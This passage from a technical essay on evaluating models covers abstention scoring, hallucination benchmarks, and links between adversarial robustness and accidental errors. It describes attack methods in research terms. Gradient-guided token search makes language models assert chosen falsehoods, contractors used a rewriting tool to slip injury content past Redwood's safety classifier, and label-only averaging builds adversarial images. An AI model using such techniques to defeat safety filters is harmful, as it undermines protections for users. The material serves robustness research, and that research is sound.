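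Simhi and colleagues compared the questions on which different models hallucinate and found that real models have failures that other models don't share. The safest remedy is not to filter the prompts at all. If the tester needs hard prompts, a third model can select them. It should be no more closely related to one of the tested models than to the other, so an earlier version of the baseline would be a bad choice.

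Public benchmarks can contain the same bias. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) starts from questions that interest many users but keeps only those that remain difficult for models. A model used for this filtering is at a disadvantage on the benchmark, as ResNet-50 is on ImageNet-A.

### Scoring a model that may abstain

Suppose the baseline answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and abstains on 10. The modified model answers 45 correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on 45. The last column shows the baseline after the tester withholds 35 of its answers at random.

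| Measure | Baseline | Modified | Baseline, 35 answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 45 | 36.7 |
| Wrong answers per question | 30% | 10% | 18% |
| Wrong answers per attempt | 33% | 18% | 33% |
| Right minus wrong | 30 | 35 | 18 |

The modified model answers a third as many questions wrongly and scores slightly higher on right minus wrong answers, but it gives 15 fewer right answers. Withholding answers at random also reduces the share of questions answered wrongly, from 30% to 18%, without improving the model's judgment.

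Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, therefore compare error rates per attempt at the same rate of abstention. The tester gives each of the baseline's answers a confidence score, for example by asking the question several times and measuring how well the answers agree. The tester then withholds the least confident answers until both models abstain equally often. In the example, the baseline would match the modified model if 20 of the 35 withheld answers were wrong, so the modification shows a gain only if fewer than 20 were wrong.

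If two models abstain equally often, one can make fewer errors only by answering more accurately or by better choosing which questions to abstain on. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects for TruthRL, a method that trains a model to abstain. On average, the original model had answered 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained incorrectly. Using a good confidence score to decide when the original model should abstain gave a similar figure, 84.6%, so TruthRL's advantage came from answering more accurately. Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and withheld their doubtful answers afterwards. These models had a modest lead over TruthRL, with an average error rate 1.5 points lower and better results in 17 of 27 comparisons.

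Changing a network's internal activations can also shift its abstention rate. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), pushing Gemma 3 27B's activations from low toward high confidence lowered abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%. A designer could therefore push activations toward low confidence and greatly reduce the number of wrong answers without increasing the number of questions the model can answer correctly.

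### Why common scoring rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing therefore never lowers the score, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that abstains when uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit.

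The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer that is right with probability *p* then has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

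If each wrong answer loses *k* points, the baseline in the example scores 60 − 30*k* and the modified model scores 45 − 10*k*. The modified model scores higher when *k* is above 0.75, so the choice between them depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. This calculation reuses answers the models have already given. If the instructions state a threshold, both models may answer more or less often, so each threshold needs its own run.

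Kalai and colleagues also argue that hallucinations persist because developers train models to do well on tests that reward guessing. They support this plausible claim with theory and a survey of benchmarks, but they don't run an experiment that changes the scoring. Changing the reward may not be enough. TruthRL already gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, and when Zhang and colleagues retrained it with different rewards for abstaining, its answer rate barely changed.

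### Current benchmarks

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, consists of short factual questions that models answer without searching the web. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned version with 1,000 questions. When the cleaned version came out, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on both, ahead of newer models such as GPT-5.

AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, scores abstention explicitly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. With *c* correct, *i* incorrect and *p* partly correct answers, and *a* abstentions, the two main scores are

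$$\text{index}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The index is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers per 100 questions. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. The baseline in the earlier example answered 30% of all questions wrong and 33% of the questions it attempted, but its hallucination rate is 75%. Anyone reporting a "hallucination rate" therefore has to state what the number of wrong answers is divided by.

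When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with an index of 4.8. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth. The best index rose to 33 by April 2026 and to 44 in September, when GPT-6 Astra led. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* then dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. In early November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the new version with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

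Neither accuracy nor the hallucination rate is enough to rank models. In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but an index of only 20. It must therefore have answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, or 86% of those it didn't get right. In September, Artificial Analysis measured the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably abstained on almost everything it didn't know. Among the November leaders, the published scores imply these rough shares of all questions:

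| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Both benchmarks mainly test gaps in a model's knowledge and its decision to abstain. Their questions are clear and precise, so a modification that only made a model less sensitive to misleading wording might leave its score unchanged. Jackson and colleagues also filtered their questions by testing them on models from many developers, which could introduce the selection bias described above.

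### Changes to a model's activations

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, changed part of a single layer to make a model abstain when it lacks knowledge. They asked the original model each question ten times and called a question "known" after at least seven right answers and "unknown" after at least seven wrong ones. They then computed the average activation for each group at the chosen layer and trained the layer to shift its activations on unknown questions by

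$$\alpha\,(\bar a_{\text{unknown}}-\bar a_{\text{known}})$$

where α sets the strength, and on known questions in the opposite direction. The table gives results for held-out questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions. SFT, DPO and GRPO are standard ways of fine-tuning a model.

| Version | Wrong answers, unknown questions | Refusals, known questions | Accuracy, known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
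| Original | 74.4% | 18.2% | 91.1% |
| SFT | 24.0% | 20.9% | 85.7% |
| DPO | 24.9% | 19.2% | 84.0% |
| GRPO | 24.2% | 21.1% | 81.0% |
| CASAL | 23.4% | 19.1% | 84.3% |

Wrong answers on unknown questions fell by 51 points while refusals on known questions hardly changed, so the model did not become more likely to abstain on everything. Using the original model to choose the unknown questions slightly favors the trained versions, but with ten samples, the effect of chance is too small to explain such a large drop. The original model's accuracy and refusal rate add up to more than 100%, so accuracy presumably covers only the questions it answered. In that case, wrong answers on known questions rose from about 7% to 13% under CASAL.

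Ordinary fine-tuning reduced hallucination by almost as much, so most of the gain comes from training the model to abstain. CASAL's clearest advantage is efficiency, since Yang and colleagues report that it used about 30 times less computation and 20 times less training data than the fine-tuning methods. They also report that CASAL reduced hallucination from 50.7% to 11.7% on an unfamiliar dataset, EntityQA. But the baseline hallucination rate and accuracy listed for EntityQA are identical to those listed for another dataset, so this result needs checking.

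In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) studied longer answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to find doubtful claims and to reward the model for retracting or correcting them. The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 of those 58 points came from the retrained model making fewer false claims. The rest came from corrections during the answer, each chosen as the best of 32 attempts. The original model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections already reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%, so it is a better baseline than the original model alone.

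Researchers have also looked for individual neurons that cause hallucination. *H-Neurons* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons that predict it and tests the effect of changing their activity. A re-test, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), found that suppressing such neurons changed accuracy more than suppressing random ones. But the selected neurons appear to be samples from larger correlated groups, and none mattered on all three question sets, so a designer could not expect to eliminate hallucination in general by removing them.

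All these studies modify the weights or activations of an existing architecture, so none of them tests a new one.

### Are hallucinations adversarial examples?

In *LLM Lies*, Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) argue that hallucinations may be "another view of adversarial examples". They took simple factual questions that a model answered correctly and wrote a false answer to each. A gradient-guided search, similar to GCG, then replaced tokens in the prompt to make the false answer more likely. One version replaced only a few tokens of the original question, while the other started from random tokens and produced text meaningless to people.

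| Model | A few tokens replaced | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 92.31% | 80.77% |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 53.85% | 30.77% |

Every success rate is a multiple of 1/26, so the test probably used only 26 questions. That would make the 95% confidence interval for the 53.85% success rate about 35% to 71%. Both models are also old and small. It is still credible that a search can find prompts that make a model state a chosen falsehood, because *SECA* later found more natural wordings that have the same effect.

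Yao and colleagues also give a proof that changes to the input can make an attention block produce any desired output. The proof replaces every input token's embedding with the target token's, so attention averages identical values and returns the target's value. Because it sets no limit on the size of the perturbation, the proof shows that an attacker with full control of the input controls the output, but it doesn't imply anything about small or accidental changes.

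The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary hallucinations have the same cause. As in the linear example, a search can find inputs that would almost never occur by chance. Replacing tokens also garbled many of the questions, and in one case the search inserted part of the false answer into the prompt. Most importantly, the attack started from questions the model could answer. An adversarial example needs a nearby input that the model gets right, and no such input exists if the model never learned the fact in question, such as someone's birthday.

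The comparison is more plausible for questions the model can answer but gets wrong after a harmless change of wording, as in the experiment by Simhi and colleagues. Yao and colleagues' defense points to a way to test it. The defense refuses to answer when the model is very uncertain about its first token, as measured by the entropy of its prediction. At one threshold, it accepted every original question and rejected 61.5% of the prompts with a few replaced tokens and 46.1% of the random prompts. But the model had answered all the original questions correctly, so it is unknown whether it is similarly uncertain when it hallucinates on ordinary questions.

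A more direct test would be to collect false answers that users received, have other people reword the questions, and count how often the answers become correct. The tester would also need to rerun the original wording, since some errors disappear by chance. If rewording helped much more than rerunning, many ordinary errors would at least behave like adversarial examples. The tester would need further evidence to show that both share a mechanism, such as interference between features stored in the same neurons.

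## Whether resistance to attack and fewer accidental errors go together

If attacks and accidental inputs exposed the same weakness, a designer could run one test and claim both results. Designers may be tempted to test only for accidental errors, because counting errors on noisy images is much easier than designing attacks. There is a good argument that the two kinds of error are connected, but it also shows how misleading it can be to substitute one result for the other.

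### From errors in noise to the nearest adversarial example

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. A noise test measures how often random changes to an image put it in that set, while an attack searches for the point in the set nearest to the image.

Suppose the errors fill a half-space whose flat boundary lies at distance *d* from the image. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. As in the proof for randomized smoothing, only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, so the noisy image is an error with probability μ = Φ(−*d*/σ). This gives

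$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

This is the smoothing radius with *p* = 1 − μ, although here it only estimates a distance and guarantees nothing. For σ = 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1, it gives:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

Cutting the accidental error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance an attacker has to move an input to cause an error. Doubling that distance again would require an error rate of about one in 10²¹, which is too low for any tester to confirm by sampling.

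A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image lies 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5 from the original, while at a 1% error rate the nearest error is more than 20 times closer. To withstand every attack within RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a linear classifier would need an error rate on these noisy images below about 3 in 10 million.

### How good the approximation is

Ford and colleagues tested how well the half-space prediction holds for real error sets, which are not half-spaces. For many test images, they measured the noise level at which the error rate reached 1% and used PGD to look for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images fell close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

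For single images, the formula's prediction can be far from the distance at which an attack finds an error. For one CIFAR-10 image, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159. (The paper gives the error rate as 0.21%, but its prediction fits 2.1%, so 0.21% is probably a misprint.) For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the predicted distance was 0.246. An attack aimed at the wrong label that the noise had produced succeeded at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance, though the two aren't exactly comparable because the prediction counted only one wrong label.

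In principle, the formula can fail in either direction. Random noise would almost never land in a tiny pocket of errors right next to the image, but an attacker could easily reach it. It is also possible for all the errors to lie outside a sphere around the image. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, that sphere could have a radius of about 5.7, far larger than the perturbations attackers are usually allowed.

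The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits the second possibility, but only for noisy images. For a given error rate, noisy images are farthest from the errors when the errors fill a half-space. So if the error rate in noise is μ, at least half of the *noisy* images must lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the network's architecture. In the example, half of them are within 0.23 of one. A network can therefore resist attacks on noisy images only if it also makes very few errors in noise. A low error rate in noise doesn't guarantee this resistance, though, because it sets no minimum distance to the errors.

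### Training for one and testing the other

If resistance to attack and fewer accidental errors were closely connected, training against attacks should reduce accidental errors, and training on noise should help against attacks. Ford and colleagues found some evidence of both effects. Training on noisy images moderately improved resistance to small attacks, although adversarial training improved it more. The results for accidental errors depended heavily on the type of corruption. The table gives percent accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five severity levels.

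| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise (σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all types | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images by 4.6 points on average. But it lowered accuracy in fog by 17.7 points, and in the thickest fog from 77% to 44%. Someone building a camera for foggy roads would have made a serious mistake by relying on either the network's resistance to attack or its average corruption score.

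Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for MNIST's handwritten digits is a sharper exception. It resists small ℓ∞ changes, apparently because it learned to round pixels toward black or white, but under random "pepper" noise it scored 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary network. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers attacks on noisy images, not clean ones.

Testing with noise can still help expose a bad defense. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defenses that earlier attacks had shown to mask gradients, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none reduced errors in Gaussian noise. If a modified architecture seems to resist attacks but does no better in noise, gradient masking is a likely explanation. As the MNIST network shows, this result does not prove gradient masking, but it is a reason to run more attacks.

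### A text filter tested both ways

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, measured both kinds of failure on a language task in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They used a language model to continue short stories and trained a classifier to block any continuation in which a character was injured. A failure was a continuation with an injury that the classifier let through.

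The researchers then trained the classifier on three sets of adversarial examples. Contractors wrote the first set by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples to make the second, and contractors wrote the third with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. Attackers had no perturbation budget, so they could write anything as long as people agreed that it described an injury.

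| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious continuations missed, ordinary samples | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

After the training, attackers took about twice as long to find a failure, but the number of accidental failures didn't change. The unchanged count is weak evidence that the training had no effect on accidents, because even a perfect classifier would have beaten the original by only two snippets, too small a difference to detect reliably (*z* ≈ 1.4 in McNemar's test). The original classifier made so few accidental errors largely because Ziegler and colleagues had set a very strict threshold, at which it also blocked about a quarter of harmless snippets.

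The study is better evidence against using accident rates as a proxy for security. A contractor with the tool could beat the filter in 13 minutes, even though a random sample of 100,033 snippets turned up only two failures, or about one per 50,000. A tester who saw only that rate might call the filter extremely safe. The doubled time was also measured on these particular attackers. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently.

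### Comparisons across many networks

Measuring how often resistance to attack and fewer accidental errors go together requires testing many networks. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 adversarially robust image classifiers on shifted data, including corrupted images and new photographs. They also attacked the shifted images, so their main measure, robust accuracy under shift, reflects the effects of both the attack and the shift.

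Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 to 27 percentage points on shifted images, depending on the dataset and norm. Networks with higher robust accuracy on ordinary images usually had higher robust accuracy on shifted ones, and the relationship was roughly linear. The best networks also lost the most percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the leader fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, while a much weaker network fell from 43.3% to 25.3%. New architectures and larger networks mostly gave little or no benefit beyond what the linear relationship predicted.

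One network, trained with a method called HAT, lost 46 points when the attacked images also contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average drop of 9 points.

None of this means that a network with high robust accuracy makes fewer accidental errors. For that, the relevant figures are the accuracies on shifted images that nobody attacked, which Li and colleagues also list. For the 20 CIFAR-10 networks in their main comparison, robust accuracy on ordinary images ranges from 43% to 71%. Yet every one of these networks loses between 16 and 19 points of accuracy when the images shift without an attack. Here are three of them, in percent:

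| Network | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.2 | 88.7 | 70.6 |
| DyART, WideResNet-28-10 | 64.7 | 93.6 | 77.2 |
| MART, WideResNet-28-10 | 56.7 | 87.5 | 70.2 |

DDPM is slightly more robust to attack than DyART but makes many more accidental errors. It makes only slightly fewer accidental errors than MART, although its accuracy under attack is 9.5 points higher. Among these networks, clean accuracy predicts accidental errors much better than robust accuracy does.

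All 20 were trained to resist attacks, so we can't use them to measure what that training makes worse. Liu and colleagues compared 55 ImageNet models in ARES-Bench, including ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same architectures. For a given architecture, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack but lowered it on most of the shifted datasets. They attribute the drop to adversarial training making a network rely more on shapes and learn features that carry over poorly to real-world shifts. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unshifted data too, so some of the drop may not be specific to shifted data.

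Croce and colleagues' RobustBench analysis found that robust networks were significantly underconfident, meaning that their confidence was lower than their accuracy. A robust network could therefore wrongly reject more images than its baseline at the same confidence threshold, so the tester has to set the threshold separately for each network.

### Superposition as a possible common cause

The geometry of errors doesn't explain what inside a network produces them. One candidate is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "has whiskers", that corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. In *n* dimensions, at most *n* directions can be at right angles to each other, so if a network represents more than *n* features, some of their directions must overlap, and activating one feature partly activates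 others.

Let **v**<sub>j</sub> be the direction of feature *j*, with length 1, and *a*<sub>j</sub> its strength. When later layers read feature *j*, they get

$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(\mathbf v_j\cdot\mathbf v_i)$$

where the sum is interference from the other features. Suppose 100 of them overlap with "cat" by 0.1, some positively and some negatively. An ordinary picture activates only a few. Three at full strength add at most 0.3, which the network can learn to ignore. An attacker instead activates all 100 at a strength of 0.1, each with the sign that helps, and the total is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The network reads this as a full-strength cat. With random signs, the standard deviation of the total would be only 0.1. This is the arithmetic of the linear classifier again, with features in place of pixels.

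Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack, using small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The vulnerability figures come from a one-step attack, so they probably understate the damage a stronger attack could do. On ResNet-18, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition. They couldn't measure superposition directly, but a separate network that breaks activations into individual features worked better on the more robust versions of ResNet-18, as expected if those versions have less superposition.

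Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first circulated in October 2025, worked out which change to the input best exploits the overlaps between features. In small linear networks, PGD found almost the same change, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. PGD should find it with or without superposition, though, because the best change in a linear network is the gradient of the difference between two scores. The results on transfer are more informative. As separately trained networks came to arrange their features in similar ways, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Attacks on image transformers with an artificially narrow layer also had the predicted structure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for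 it.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network stop representing features that an attacker can easily overwrite. Elimadi built a dataset with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. At all four settings tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features, while an ordinary network kept all 100 at two of the settings. But by a rough calculation, the attack budget was at least about five times the largest value a weak feature could take, so keeping those features would have been of little use to the network. The experiment was also small, run by one independent researcher, and limited to settings where adversarial training had a visible effect.

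None of these experiments measures hallucination. They use toy networks and image classifiers, so they don't directly support the claim by Yao and colleagues that hallucinations are another view of adversarial examples. An odd but innocent prompt could conceivably activate an unlucky combination of features and lead a language model to state something false. If so, smaller overlaps could make such errors much rarer, since the half-space formula links a modest gain in distance to a huge drop in accidents. But if a network reduces overlaps by discarding weak features, as Elimadi suggests, it may also lose rarely needed facts and so hallucinate more. Finding out which effect is larger would require testing both a modified language model and its baseline for hallucination.

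### How an accident becomes an attack

Suppose one prompt in a million makes a chatbot give dangerous advice. A typical user will never see it. But once somebody finds that prompt, anyone can copy it, and the failure rate for those who do may be close to 100%, because the input distribution *D′* has changed even though the network hasn't.

An attacker can also average accidental errors to find one much closer to the original image. Ford and colleagues added random noise of typical length 2.8 to one CIFAR-10 image, which caused an error about 1.7% of the time, and averaged many of the noisy images that the network got wrong. The network also got the average wrong, though it was only 0.33 from the original. PGD, with full access to the gradients, found an error at a distance of 0.12.

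Averaging works because the noisy images that cause errors are all shifted slightly toward the boundary. The average keeps this shared shift, while the rest of the noise largely cancels out. If the errors fill a half-space, the average of any number of them is also an error. With these figures, averaging 100 errors would give a distance of about 0.30, and collecting them would take about 6,000 random trials. An attacker could do this using only the predicted labels.

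Attackers can sometimes exploit an accidental error without refining it. An ImageNet network trained on noisy images classified 57% of pictures correctly under the strongest Gaussian noise in a standard benchmark. On the benchmark's published files, which have the same noise but are also JPEG-compressed, it scored 10%. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. A tester would record the drop as an accidental error caused by the file format, but anyone who knows about it can fool the network by saving a noisy picture as a JPEG.

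### Four outcomes and what they allow

A designer who runs both tests against a matched baseline can get one of four results. In the table, "gain" means an improvement large enough to support the claim the designer fixed beforehand. In the attack test, the improvement must also survive adaptive attacks.

| Attack test | Accident test | What the designer may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Gain | More robust within the stated threat model, and fewer errors on the tested kinds of unusual input |
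| Gain | No gain | More robust within the stated threat model, with no claim about accidents or hallucination |
| No gain | Gain | Fewer errors on the tested kinds of unusual input, with no claim about attackers |
| No gain | No gain | No improvement shown |

A gain in both tests doesn't show that one mechanism produced both, because the modification may have two separate effects. "No gain" can mean that results got worse, which the designer should report, or that the test was too small to detect a difference. Redwood's accident test was too small to detect one.

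Which gains matter depends on who supplies the inputs and how much harm a single error can do. A program that sorts a biologist's photographs of wild animals has no obvious attacker, and a few mistakes do little harm. Its owner should care about how accurately it sorts photographs from new places, and would be unwise to give up that accuracy for resistance to attack. Similarly, a lower hallucination rate is worth having in a language model that answers staff questions from a company's own trusted documents, even if the model is as easy to jailbreak as before.

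Spam filters, malware detectors and agents that read web pages face people who profit from errors and can try repeatedly. These systems need a defense that improves robustness to adaptive attacks. They also need to be tested for accidental errors, because most of their inputs are harmless and a filter that blocks too many of them is useless.

Systems in which one failure could be catastrophic need to be tested for both resistance to attack and accidental errors, even if nobody wants to attack them. Ziegler and colleagues describe two goals in such settings, good average performance and the avoidance of any catastrophic failure. Random testing can measure average performance but soon becomes impractical for checking that catastrophic failures are rare enough, since showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A directed search like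 that of Redwood's contractors finds failures much faster, but it can't measure how often they will occur in normal use.
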